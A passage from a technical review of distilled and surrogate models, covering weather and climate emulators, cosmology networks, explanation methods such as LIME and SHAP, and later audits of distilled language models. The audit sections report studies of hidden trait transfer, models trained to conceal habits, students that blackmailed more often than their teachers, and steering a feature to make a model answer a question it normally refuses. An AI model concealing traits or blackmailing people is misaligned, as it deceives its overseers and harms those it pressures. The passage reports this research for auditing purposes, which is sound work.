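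The sea-ice features have better support, because MacMillan and Ouellette compared them with an index from the US National Snow and Ice Data Center. But sea ice grows and shrinks every year, so a feature that only followed the seasons would look similar. A stricter test would check whether the features also follow unusual years. MacMillan and Ouellette present their result as a correlation.

The errors in ERA5 allow a more direct test. A researcher could check which features respond to the false warmth over Ethiopia. They could also train the same architecture on the American reanalysis MERRA-2 or the Japanese JRA-3Q and see which features remain. Features that disappeared would probably reflect ECMWF's model, unless they also disappeared after retraining on ERA5 with new random weights.

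### Less orderly features in a fluid emulator

*Sparse Probes and Murky Physics* (Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, 2026) applied the same method to Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter emulator from the research group Polymathic AI, trained on simulations of nineteen kinds of physical system. The system studied was one of the simplest, in which layers of fluid slide past each other and roll up into vortices. The simulator solves known equations for this flow, so the teacher's errors should be small.

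Their autoencoder had 22,528 features, far too many to inspect by hand. They ranked them with a quantity called enstrophy,

E = ∫ |ω|² dx,

where ω measures how fast the fluid is spinning at each point. The total activation of the best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy over the course of one simulation. But roughly a tenth of all the features passed the test for significance, which required a correlation of only 0.30. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald had set this threshold by shuffling the time steps. Shuffling destroys gradual trends, so a feature that merely drifted upwards or downwards during the simulation could pass.

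Early in two simulations with different viscosities, the same features marked the same kinds of region, such as one side of the boundary between two layers. This agreement soon ended, and similar-looking vortices no longer activated the same features. The features also didn't correspond neatly to the usual ways physicists decompose a flow.

The GraphCast and Walrus studies addressed different questions, so they don't show that GraphCast learned physics and Walrus did not. MacMillan and Ouellette searched for a feature matching a labelled event with a definite location, then intervened on that feature. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald relied on one number for the whole fluid and did not intervene. They warn that their choice of layer, autoencoder or ranking may have hidden a more orderly structure. Even one step ahead, Walrus also produced too little energy at medium scales and too much at small ones.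 These are the student's own errors, but the researchers could not establish how they relate to its features.

### Eight climate emulators with one teacher

An emulator can forecast the weather accurately even if it misrepresents the causes of long-term change. The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) tests emulators over decades. Participants train their emulators on ERA5 for 1979–2014 and then run them to 2024, supplying only observed sea surface temperature and sea ice extent. They leave out carbon dioxide and other human influences. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, November 2026) compared eight such emulators with ERA5 and with physics-based climate models.

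All eight emulators had the same teacher, so differences between them must come mainly from their designs and training. In ERA5, land warmed by 0.96°C between 1981 and 2014. Most runs of the physics-based models warmed by between 0.63 and 1.06°C, while the emulators' runs ranged from a cooling of 0.28°C to a warming of 1.18°C. MD-1p5 cooled slightly, and ACE2-1-ERA5 barely warmed. Two emulators from the ArchesWeather family had sudden jumps in land temperature, at dates that varied from run to run. NeuralGCM, which solves physical equations for large-scale winds and learns only the rest, matched the physics-based models most closely. Overall, the emulators' trends in temperature and humidity were spread two to six times as widely as those of the physics-based models.

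Most of the emulators also cooled the stratosphere, which matches ERA5. The main causes of that cooling are rising carbon dioxide and ozone loss, but the emulators received neither as an input. Baxter and colleagues explain this as an omitted variable. The sea surface warmed while carbon dioxide rose, so an emulator can use sea surface temperature as a stand-in for carbon dioxide, just as the river teacher used rainfall as a stand-in for snowmelt.

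Suppose, using invented numbers, that carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere by 1°C while the sea warms by 0.5°C. An emulator that receives only sea temperatures can fit this record by cooling the stratosphere by 2°C for every degree the sea warms. It would then be badly wrong in an experiment where the sea warms and carbon dioxide stays the same. A researcher who traced the cooling inside the emulator would find a real computation of stratospheric temperature from sea temperature, but that computation would not describe how the atmosphere works.

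The southern jet stream has moved towards the pole in summer. Two emulators similarly reproduced this movement without the growing temperature contrast between the subtropics and the polar region that normally accompanies it.

The clearest case of memorisation concerns the winds high above the equator. They reverse direction in a cycle of a little over two years, which arises within the atmosphere and isn't driven by the sea surface. Only one emulator, cBottle-1-3, reproduced this cycle. Its winds had a correlation with ERA5 of 0.98 from 1980 to 2014, but −0.1 from 2015 to 2024, after its training period.

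This is possible because cBottle-1-3 generates each state of the atmosphere separately from the date and that month's sea temperatures, so it can't carry a wind pattern from one month to the next. Baxter and colleagues conclude that it used the sea temperatures to retrieve the stratosphere of the matching training month. A probe trained and tested on the training years would probably find the wind cycle in the model's activations, and only later data would expose the mistake. The model's year-to-year changes in land temperature, which depend heavily on the sea surface, continued to follow ERA5 after 2014 (0.87, against 0.78 in training), although its land was by then too cold on average.

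### Fixing carbon dioxide

Baxter and colleagues also tested ACE2-ERA5, an emulator from outside the project that does take carbon dioxide as an input. They ran it 37 times with the observed rise in carbon dioxide and 37 times with carbon dioxide held at its training average, using the same observed sea temperatures in both sets. For comparison, they used physics-based models run with and without changes in human and other external influences. The table gives the share of each trend that remained when these inputs were fixed.

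| Trend from 1981 to 2014 | Physics-based models | ACE2-ERA5 |
|---|---|---|
| Warming over land | about 67% | almost none |
| Wave pattern in summer winds over Europe | 31% | 31% |
| Strength of those waves | 69% | 68% |

In the physics-based models, most of the land warming comes from the warmer ocean. ACE2-ERA5 produced almost all of that warming through its carbon dioxide input, and the warming of the tropical atmosphere also disappeared when that input was held constant. Yet it divided the European wind trends between ocean warming and carbon dioxide almost exactly as the physics-based models did. A student may therefore have the right causes for one quantity and the wrong ones for another, so testing one doesn't show whether the other is right.

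The physics-based models also have errors, and show almost twice as much warming in the upper tropical atmosphere as ERA5. But scientists can use them to change one influence at a time. In the historical record, carbon dioxide and sea temperature rise together, so a student trained on it has little basis for separating their effects. Baxter and colleagues describe how Clark and colleagues addressed this by training an emulator on physics-based simulations and breaking the link between carbon dioxide and time. The emulator then divided surface warming between the two causes more realistically.

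Several of these failures came from the student's shortcuts, not from errors in the teacher. ERA5 correctly showed that land had warmed, that the stratosphere had cooled, and that the equatorial winds kept reversing after 2014. The emulators reproduced the stratospheric cooling, but for the wrong reason. A better reanalysis would not have prevented these failures, and comparing the emulators with ERA5 over the training years would have missed the problems with the stratosphere, the wind cycle and carbon dioxide.

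For tropical humidity, by contrast, the teacher may be wrong. ERA5 has a drop in humidity before about 1993 that other reanalyses do not share and that may be an artifact. Most of the emulators did not reproduce it, but they also underestimated trends in regional winds that were present in their training data. They are trained to make accurate predictions over hours to months, averaged over the globe, and a slow regional trend has little effect on that average. They may have missed the humidity drop for this reason, rather than because they recognised an error in ERA5.

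### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Researchers who use simulated planets can rule out errors by the teacher almost entirely. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits that obeyed Newton's law of gravitation. The model accurately predicted the movements of planets in solar systems outside its training data.

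They then fine-tuned it on a small amount of data to predict the force on a planet. If it had organised what it knew about orbits around Newton's law, this should have been easy. To see which law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The right answer is

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The search returned formulas that made no physical sense, and they differed from one sample of solar systems to another. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model relied on rules specific to its task.

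One reason the student could predict so well without the inverse-square law is that an ellipse with the right timing is enough to predict where a planet will be. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. The teacher's outputs contained evidence of the law, but the student did not need to extract it to predict the next position.

The experiment measures what the model can easily be adapted to do. A probe with plenty of data could still read the force from the model's activations. But the probe might do this by calculating the force itself from positions, in which case its success would be weak evidence about how the model predicts orbits.

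### Changing the simulator

Cosmologists often have several simulators of the same process, so they can test whether what a student learns from one holds in another. The CAMELS project has produced thousands of small simulated universes using different codes. The codes handle gravity in much the same way but use different approximations for processes too small to simulate directly, such as the stellar explosions that drive gas out of galaxies.

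Villaescusa-Navarro, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Cosmology with one galaxy?*, trained networks to infer a simulated universe's matter density, Ωm, from the properties of a single galaxy. Ωm is expressed as a fraction of the density that would make space flat, and it ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. On new universes from the same code, the networks were precise to about 10%. But networks trained on the IllustrisTNG simulations usually failed on galaxies from another code, SIMBA, and vice versa.

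The researchers had a plausible physical explanation for the networks' success. They removed galaxy properties one at a time, retrained the networks, and found that the most important properties were the total mass of stars and the maximum speed at which matter orbits in the galaxy. In a universe with more matter, a galaxy with a given mass of stars should contain more dark matter, so its stars and gas should orbit faster. Both codes show this trend, but they produce galaxies with quite different properties, and the precise rule a network learns from one code doesn't hold in the other. An interpretation can therefore identify a relationship that is probably real even though the student's exact version of it is specific to its teacher.

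Networks that used the positions and properties of many galaxies had the same problem. In *Learning cosmology and clustering with cosmic graphs* (2022), networks trained on IllustrisTNG gave estimates too high for SIMBA, and those trained on SIMBA gave estimates too low for IllustrisTNG. These opposite errors would arise if SIMBA's galaxies resemble those of a denser universe in IllustrisTNG. *Learning the Universe* (2024), which used the brightness and colours of galaxies, also found poor transfer between codes and attributed it mainly to their different recipes for small-scale physics.

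A network that works on a second simulator may still fail on a third. *The CAMELS project* (2023) examined a network trained on IllustrisTNG maps of matter to estimate σ8, a measure of how unevenly matter is distributed. The network also worked on maps from SIMBA, but its estimates were biased on maps from a third simulator, ASTRID, even though ASTRID's maps look more like IllustrisTNG's than SIMBA's do. Similarly, when students of two teachers share a feature, both teachers may be missing the same thing.

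In *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite* (September 2026), Nagamine, Oku and colleagues investigated why such a transfer fails. They took a network trained on IllustrisTNG and applied it, without retraining, to 201 universes simulated with a new code that models exploding stars differently. Of these, 46 contained more galaxies than any of the network's training examples. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) errors.

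| Test universes | Error in Ωm | Error in σ8 |
|---|---|---|
| New universes from IllustrisTNG | 0.035 | 0.093 |
| All 201 from the new code | 0.132 | 0.124 |
| The 155 within the training range of galaxy numbers | 0.053 | 0.107 |

Most of the additional error in Ωm came from universes outside the training range. So a network can fail on a new simulator because the inputs are unfamiliar, even if the rule it learned is reasonable within its training range. A researcher who ignored this would attribute too much of the error to the peculiarities of the original teacher.

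The network's error bars were much too small. If they were accurate, the squared error divided by the squared error bar would average about 1. Across all 201 universes, it averaged about 30 for Ωm and 25 for σ8, even after Nagamine and colleagues excluded the most extreme cases. Within the training range, it was still 22 for σ8.

One controlled experiment shows a simulator's influence directly. The new code turns gas into particles that represent groups of stars, and a setting limits how many of these each gas particle can produce. Nagamine and colleagues raised that limit from one to four while keeping the same universe. The number of galaxies rose from about 5,100 to 9,200, probably because smaller star particles release energy in smaller bursts, which suppress star formation less effectively. The network's estimate of σ8 rose from 0.74 to 0.89 and its estimate of Ωm fell from 0.34 to 0.31,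 although neither true value had changed.

These tests keep the same student and change only the test data, unlike the teacher swaps used with language models. They can show that a student's rule fails under another simulator, but not what the student would have learned from that simulator. They also don't show which simulator is closer to the real universe, which would require observations of real galaxies.

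### A drawing habit that carries information

A teacher's habit can also be useful. AlphaFold 3, a model from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other molecules. Many proteins contain disordered stretches, which have no fixed shape. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) report in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that generative models like AlphaFold 3 tend to invent plausible, compact structures for these stretches.

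To prevent AlphaFold 3 from producing false structures in disordered stretches of protein, its developers added structures predicted by an earlier model, AlphaFold-Multimer, to the training data. AlphaFold-Multimer usually predicts these stretches as long, extended loops. AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same and produced far fewer false structures.

The loops misrepresent the protein's shape, because a disordered stretch moves between many shapes instead of staying extended. But their location indicates where the protein is likely to be disordered. If a researcher found a feature in AlphaFold 3 that produced these loops, a teacher swap might well trace it to AlphaFold-Multimer, and the researcher might then dismiss it as an artifact. Laboratory measurements of disorder would show that the feature corresponds to a real property of the protein, and that only the depiction of disorder as extended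 loops came from the teacher.

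## Simple models built to explain a complex one

People use a surrogate to learn about its teacher, so the teacher's errors and tendencies no longer count as artifacts. If a bank fits a small decision tree to its credit model's outputs to find out why the model rejects applicants, the tree should copy the model's mistakes. The tree would mislead the bank if it reflected patterns in the data that the credit model doesn't use, such as a link between income and postcode.

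### Local and global surrogates

A global surrogate imitates the teacher on all inputs of interest, while a local one imitates it only around a single case, such as one loan application. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) describes LIME, a widely used local method. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, gets the teacher's prediction for each, and fits a linear formula that gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

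The usual measure of fidelity is the average of (g(x) − f(x))², where f(x) is the teacher's prediction and g(x) the surrogate's. Burger (2026) shows in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* that this score depends on which inputs the average covers. Burger trained a small network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, picked 50 points where the network was undecided, and fitted a local surrogate around each. The average squared disagreement was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the chosen point. Only 4.3% of the test points were that close, so the overall average mostly measured disagreement in places the explanation wasn't about. Training the surrogates on soft instead of hard labels made almost no difference.

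The altered copies can also be impossible. When Burger added random noise to five features in American census records, about 73% of the resulting records described people who could not exist, mostly because they had negative values for capital gains or capital losses. When both values start at zero, the noise makes at least one of them negative three times in four. A surrogate fitted to such copies partly describes the teacher's predictions for people who could not exist.

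The main danger with global surrogates is that users take high fidelity to the original model as evidence about the world. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but explained only 67% of the variation in actual costs. A linear model fitted directly to the costs explained 78%, and the network explained 87%.

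The gap between the two linear models is suspiciously large. If both were exact least-squares fits to the same data, they could differ only if the network's errors were partly a linear function of the inputs. A linear correction would then raise the network's score from 0.87 to 0.98, which is hard to believe for medical costs. Some of the gap probably comes from how Eshbaugh fitted or tested the models. But the effect is real, since the river student had the wrong weights despite perfect fidelity.

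### Simplifications that fail on new inputs

A surrogate that matches its teacher on familiar inputs can diverge from it on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers trained on strings of nested brackets, such as ([]){}, with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open, and these models did so with an attention head in their second layer.

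The researchers simplified the vectors that this head uses to decide where to attend, keeping only the few dimensions that varied most. People who study networks often do this to plot a model's internals. With four dimensions, the simplified model almost always made the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it, so someone relying on the simplification would have predicted failures that don't happen.

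The simplified vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which is enough for easy strings. Harder strings require finer distinctions. These account for little of the variation between vectors, so a method that keeps only the largest variation discards them.

Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues made the head attend only to its highest-scoring bracket. The simplified model matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than those in training, where it did slightly better than the original's accuracy of about 75%.

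They found similar gaps in models trained to complete Java code. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when they simplified an attention head that appears to copy names from earlier in the code. The simplified model then agreed with the original on 75% of repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61% in the other languages. They found no clear gap on more deeply nested Java code, perhaps because programmers' code contains other clues to the right bracket. All the models were small, and they simplified only one component at a time.

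The same risk applies to sparse autoencoders, since the activations used to train one determine which features it keeps. An autoencoder that reconstructs GraphCast's activations well for past weather might miss something that GraphCast relies on in an unprecedented storm.

Eshbaugh found a related problem with California house prices. The network was trained on the middle 80% of the income range, and its linear surrogate had a fidelity of about 0.65 both in that range and in the richest tenth. The surrogate predicted real prices less accurately than the network in the middle range but more accurately in the richest tenth, where the network became unreliable although fidelity stayed the same.

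In engineering, the teacher is often a slow simulator. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) warns that explanations of a simulator's surrogate often describe the surrogate's extrapolation errors instead of the physics. It recommends comparing several kinds of surrogate or rerunning the original simulator on selected cases. Rerunning the simulator is the stronger check, because different surrogates can share a mistake.

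### Why equally faithful surrogates disagree

Keep the river teacher at 1.5·x1, but suppose that rainfall and snowmelt have a correlation of 0.99. Consider the surrogate 0.75·x1 + 0.75·x2. Its average squared disagreement with the teacher is

2 × 0.75² × (1 − 0.99) = 0.01125,

and the teacher's predictions have a variance of 2.25. The surrogate therefore reproduces 99.5% of their variation, although it gives half the weight to an input that the teacher ignores. Only days with heavy rain and little snowmelt, or the reverse, could expose the mistake, and the data would contain very few of them.

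Burger measured how much such choices matter for 250 people in the census data. The teacher was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Shuffling features in the sample used to fit each surrogate broke the relationships between those features. This hardly changed fidelity on real records, where average disagreement stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, but it changed which feature had the largest coefficient for 16–20% of the people. Even redrawing the sample without shuffling changed the top feature for 8%.

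Decision trees are especially unstable as surrogates. Each split in a tree affects the later ones, so a small change in the sample can produce a different tree. *Approximation Trees* (2018) warns that what people learn from such a tree may depend more on the sample than on the teacher. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) tested a method intended to make these trees reproducible, but the method didn't produce a stable structure in 100 repetitions on breast cancer data.

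Querying the teacher for more labels can reduce this kind of chance variation. More labels don't help when a straight line has to approximate a curved function, because the best line depends on which part of the curve it covers. Two surrogates can then disagree even though each is correct for its own neighbourhood.

### True to the model or true to the data

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs. SHAP, the most popular software for this, starts from the average prediction and reveals the inputs one at a time. An input's credit is the change in the expected prediction when it becomes known, averaged over all possible orders. With two inputs, the credit for x2 is

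½·[v(x2) − v(none)] + ½·[v(x1, x2) − v(x1)],

where v is the expected prediction when only the listed inputs are known.

To calculate v, the user must make an assumption about the unknown inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two options. The interventional version draws the unknown inputs from their overall distribution, regardless of the known ones. The observational version, also called conditional, draws them from the values that usually accompany the known ones.

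For the river teacher, 1.5·x1, with the original correlation of 0.5 and normally distributed inputs, the two versions give these expected predictions.

| Known inputs | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Rainfall (x1) | 1.5·x1 | 1.5·x1 |
| Snowmelt (x2) | 0 | 0.75·x2 |
| Both | 1.5·x1 | 1.5·x1 |

Only the snowmelt row differs. When snowmelt is x2, rainfall averages 0.5·x2, so the teacher's prediction averages 1.5 × 0.5·x2 = 0.75·x2. The credit for snowmelt is therefore

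interventional: ½·(0 − 0) + ½·(1.5·x1 − 1.5·x1) = 0

observational: ½·(0.75·x2 − 0) + ½·(1.5·x1 − 1.5·x1) = 0.375·x2.

Rainfall receives the rest, which is 1.5·x1 in the interventional version and 1.5·x1 − 0.375·x2 in the observational version. On a day when both inputs equal 2, the teacher predicts 3. The interventional version assigns all 3 to rainfall, and the observational version assigns 2.25 to rainfall and 0.75 to snowmelt.

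The interventional value measures how the prediction would change if someone altered the snowmelt reading, and here it is zero. The observational value measures how much the snowmelt reading reveals about the prediction, and it is not zero because snowmelt tends to be high when rainfall is. A hydrologist would ask how much snowmelt adds to the river. On that day the answer is 2, which neither value gives. Both calculations use only the teacher and the distribution of its inputs, so their results would be the same if snowmelt had no effect on the river and the true law were 1.5·x1. "True to the data" here means true to the relationships among the inputs, which may differ from the causes of the outcome.

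Chen and colleagues argue that the right version of the Shapley value depends on the user's purpose. Their first case is a loan applicant who wants to know what to change to get a better decision. They trained a simple model to predict default on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the top-ranked ones to their average one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the observational one. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional value is exactly the change this test makes. The test still shows why the observational version would be a bad basis for advice, since an applicant could spend effort on a feature the model ignores.

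Their second case is a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug's success. They took real gene activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that sets many weights to zero and tends to keep only a few genes from any group that varies together. Ranking genes by observational value recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional value, because it credited relevant genes that the lasso had dropped. It would also credit an irrelevant gene that varied with a relevant one, so the ranking is useful for choosing which genes to test in a laboratory but is weak evidence about any particular gene. Interventional values did about as well when the researchers used an elastic net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated genes. The elastic net took seconds to fit, whereas preparing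 the observational calculation took six hours.

Observational values can even give credit to a feature that the model never receives. When Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths without body mass index, the index still received credit because it is correlated with features such as waist size. This would be a serious error in an account of how the model works, but an auditor might find it useful as a sign that a model is using other features in place of one its developers excluded, such as race.

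The two versions still have separate supporters. Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, concludes that every method depends on assumptions and that researchers should report which Shapley value they calculated. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) defends the observational version for questions about which features carry information. In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) consider explanations true to the data the only coherent aim when an auditor has a model's predictions but can't query it, because models with identical predictions can have different Shapley values. However, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found that observational values made analysts much more confident without making them more accurate.

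Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, point out that both versions explain a fitted model and neither identifies the process behind the data. In tests on simulated data with known causes, three variants of SHAP performed about equally well, but all three gave a high score to a decoy column that revealed the outcome without affecting it. Their own method, a network trained on simulated data sets to estimate causal effects directly, also has limits. When several causal explanations fit the same data, it averages them according to the assumptions built into its training. On real marketing data with a similar decoy, it estimated an effect of 1.03 where the true effect was zero.

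Many researchers nevertheless treat these explanations as findings about the world. Wang and colleagues reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% did this. In simulations with known answers, an accurate model was necessary for a correct explanation but not sufficient. Correlated features were the main cause of error. Equally accurate models could also have very different explanations, so Wang and colleagues suggest training several and checking whether their explanations agree. This would catch many errors but miss any that all the models share.

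### One model for the scores and another for the outcomes

An auditor who has real outcomes can distinguish how the teacher behaves from what happens in the world. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) fits two transparent models of the same kind to data on the same people. The mimic model predicts the teacher's scores, and the outcome model predicts the real outcomes. In the river example, the mimic model would have the weights (1.5, 0) and the outcome model (1, 1). Subtracting the outcome model's weights from the mimic model's shows that the teacher gives rainfall 0.5 too much weight and snowmelt 1 too little.

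For real data, the researchers used additive models, which represent each feature's effect as a curve and add the curves together. An auditor can subtract one such model from another curve by curve, which isn't possible with decision trees. The method also works without access to the teacher, as long as someone has published its scores together with the outcomes. They applied it to four scoring systems.

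| Scoring system | What it predicts | What the comparison found |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-Frisk | Whether a person stopped by New York police has a weapon | The mimic model recovered the known formula exactly |
| Chicago Police | Involvement in a shooting | The mimic model gave no importance to the eight features that police say they don't use |
| Lending Club | Default on a loan | Scores responded less than actual defaults to home ownership around the 2007–2008 housing crisis |
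| COMPAS | Reoffending | Scores differed from outcomes by age, race and gender |

The first two systems served as checks on the method. The results are encouraging, although the Stop-and-Frisk score was easy to recover because it is a sum of just three terms. In Chicago, the outcome model found useful information in the eight features that the scoring system does not use, which include race and sex. The mimic model's flat curves for these features therefore reflect the scoring system, not a lack of signal in the data.

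COMPAS is a commercial system with a secret formula. Previous offences had a very similar effect on its scores and on the outcomes. But it scored Black defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than the outcomes justified. Its scores were also too high for women and too low for men and for people aged 18 and 19.

These differences could have causes other than bias in COMPAS. The mimic model's typical error was about 2 points on a ten-point scale, and more complex models did no better. Some groups were also small, with only 3% of the people aged 18 to 20 and 19% women. The outcomes may reflect past discrimination. If they overstate reoffending by Black defendants, the comparison understates how far COMPAS overrates their risk. The race curve doesn't show that COMPAS uses race, because the mimic model may use race in place of a correlated feature that the auditors don't have.

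Tan and colleagues devised a test for such missing features. If the teacher used a feature that helps predict the outcome but that the auditors lack, both transparent models should tend to make large errors on the same people. The two models' errors had a small but clear correlation of 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS, and a correlation close to zero for the other systems. Adding 3,000 people to the mimic model's training data reduced its error only from 2.00 to 1.98, which also suggests that COMPAS uses information missing from the data.

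The test can't detect a feature that both the teacher and the auditors lack. If the river's auditors had only rainfall records, the mimic model and the outcome model would both give rainfall a weight of 1.5, so comparing them would show no difference. The test would also find nothing missing, because the mimic model would reproduce the teacher perfectly. The auditors would have to measure snowmelt to discover that the teacher ignores it.

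## What an audit of a distilled model can conclude

An auditor of a distilled model may want to know whether the student is safe to use, what it shows about its teacher, or what it shows about the world. A finding can be right about one of these and wrong about another. For example, the river student's weights describe its teacher exactly but describe the river badly. Whether that student is safe to use depends on how strongly rain and snowmelt are correlated in the valley where it is used.

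### Clean students and clean teachers

The absence of a trait in a student doesn't show that its teacher lacks it. In experiments for *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, students built on two Llama 3 models hardly changed after training on number lists from animal-loving teachers. Yet a search of the same lists recovered the animal's name, so the trait was in the data and the students had failed to absorb it. Small changes to the training brought the trait out, such as adding 16 random tokens or emojis to the student's system prompt during both training and testing, or training only the embedding matrix, the table that turns tokens into vectors. A student may therefore lack a teacher's trait only because of how its developer trained it.

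A teacher that passes an audit doesn't clear its student either. Some of Google DeepMind's students blackmailed more often than their teachers. A trait may also be easier to detect in the student than in the teacher. Prasanna, Tay and Westover tested this in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), using 14 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each trained to have a particular habit and not to disclose it. They trained students on these teachers' answers to ordinary requests. The teachers disclosed the habit in 22% of their replies to direct questions about it, and the students in 65%. Removing every training example that openly showed the habit made no significant difference.

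The students' figure comes from whichever saved version disclosed most often, but the researchers report that the result doesn't depend on this choice. They also trained a student on a teacher with no hidden habit. For 12 of the 14 habits, this student gave a matching description at most 1.5% of the time, so distillation alone doesn't produce the disclosures. The disclosure rate depended heavily on the starting weights. Students built on a different, 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained on the same answers disclosed the habit only 18% of the time, less often than the teachers did.

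An audit also applies only to the version of the student the auditor tested. Developers often quantise a model before release, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) finds that quantisation changes a preference a student has learned subliminally. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured students' animal preferences throughout training and found sudden rises that later reversed. A developer who releases an earlier checkpoint than the one the auditor tested may therefore release a student with different traits.

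### Reading the training data from activations

An auditor who has both the student and its starting model can compare their activations on text that has nothing to do with the training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 samples of web text and averaged the difference in their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They inserted this average difference into the model to see which words it made more likely, and also used it as a steering vector while the model answered unrelated requests. For a student that had learned to love cats from number lists, the likely words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they asked the steered student for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its reply included a "cozy cat coffee".

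The method was tested on 33 models whose training was known. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, and the others had been trained on bad advice, number lists or a word-guessing game. A language-model agent tried to work out what each model had been trained on.

| What the agent had | Identified the broad subject | Identified most details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
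| No activation differences, but 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues reported that the differences made the agent more than 30 times better at identifying details, but these models had trained on very narrow data. When the researchers mixed in one ordinary document for every ten training documents, the signal weakened considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent's average score exceeded the mark for naming the broad subject. Training a model to be a general chat assistant left little or no trace. The method might therefore work on a student that a bank had trained only on financial reasoning, but would probably reveal much less about DeepSeek's students, whose training data were far more varied.

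The differences seem to be a form of overfitting. In two of three models, removing the difference made predictions worse on the training documents and better on ordinary text. A narrow set of documents written by people should leave the same kind of trace. A readable trace is therefore evidence of what the training data was about, but an auditor would need other evidence to attribute the trace to a teacher.

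### Comparing unrelated models

Comparing two models by their activation differences requires them to have the same architecture. A crosscoder can compare models with different architectures, but its training favours features that both models share. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) therefore divided the dictionary of features before training. In their main experiments, they reserved 5% of the features for each model and let both models use the rest. A feature reserved for model A can't help reconstruct model B, so training doesn't favour making it shared.

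They first tested this on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, including 51 exclusive to each model. The divided crosscoder recovered more of these exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, but it usually also produced more false alarms. They consider this a good trade for safety work, because an auditor can check and discard false alarms but has no way to examine a feature the crosscoder missed.

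They then compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. One feature found only in Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Suppressing the feature made Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses, and amplifying it produced propaganda. A feature found only in Llama controlled claims of American superiority. In a second comparison, the researchers unexpectedly found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text.

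To check that these features were exclusive, they trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each feature, and compared the effects of steering both models. The political features had no equivalent effect in the other model. This means that Llama has no matching direction, though it may still have the concept of party loyalty. Most of the features the crosscoder marked as exclusive did not correspond to any important difference in behaviour.

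The party-alignment feature appeared in all five training runs, the American one in four, and some narrower features, such as one about Taiwan, in only two or three. A feature's absence from a single run is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. The method also had trouble comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version, the comparison an auditor of a distilled student most often needs. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes the tool as a way of screening models and says it doesn't determine where a feature came from.

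### Finding a trait that nobody has named

Most tests for subliminal learning require the auditor to guess the trait, because finding a preference for owls means asking about owls. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, propose a method that works without a guess. They have one teacher write several data sets for different tasks, train a separate copy of the same base model on each, and record how the weights change. They assume that the teacher's trait changes the weights by a similar amount every time, while the skills vary with the task.

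Their estimate multiplies the average change in the weights by the inverse of the changes' covariance matrix. If two directions are perpendicular and the changes along them vary independently, this divides the mean change along each direction by its variance. In the invented example below, four data sets change the weights along two directions, one for a trait and one for a skill.

| Direction | Change in each of the four data sets | Mean | Variance | Mean ÷ variance |
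|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Skill | 7, 1, 7, 1 | 4 | 9 | 0.44 |

The simple average points mostly towards the skill, by 4 to 1. After the division, the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait.

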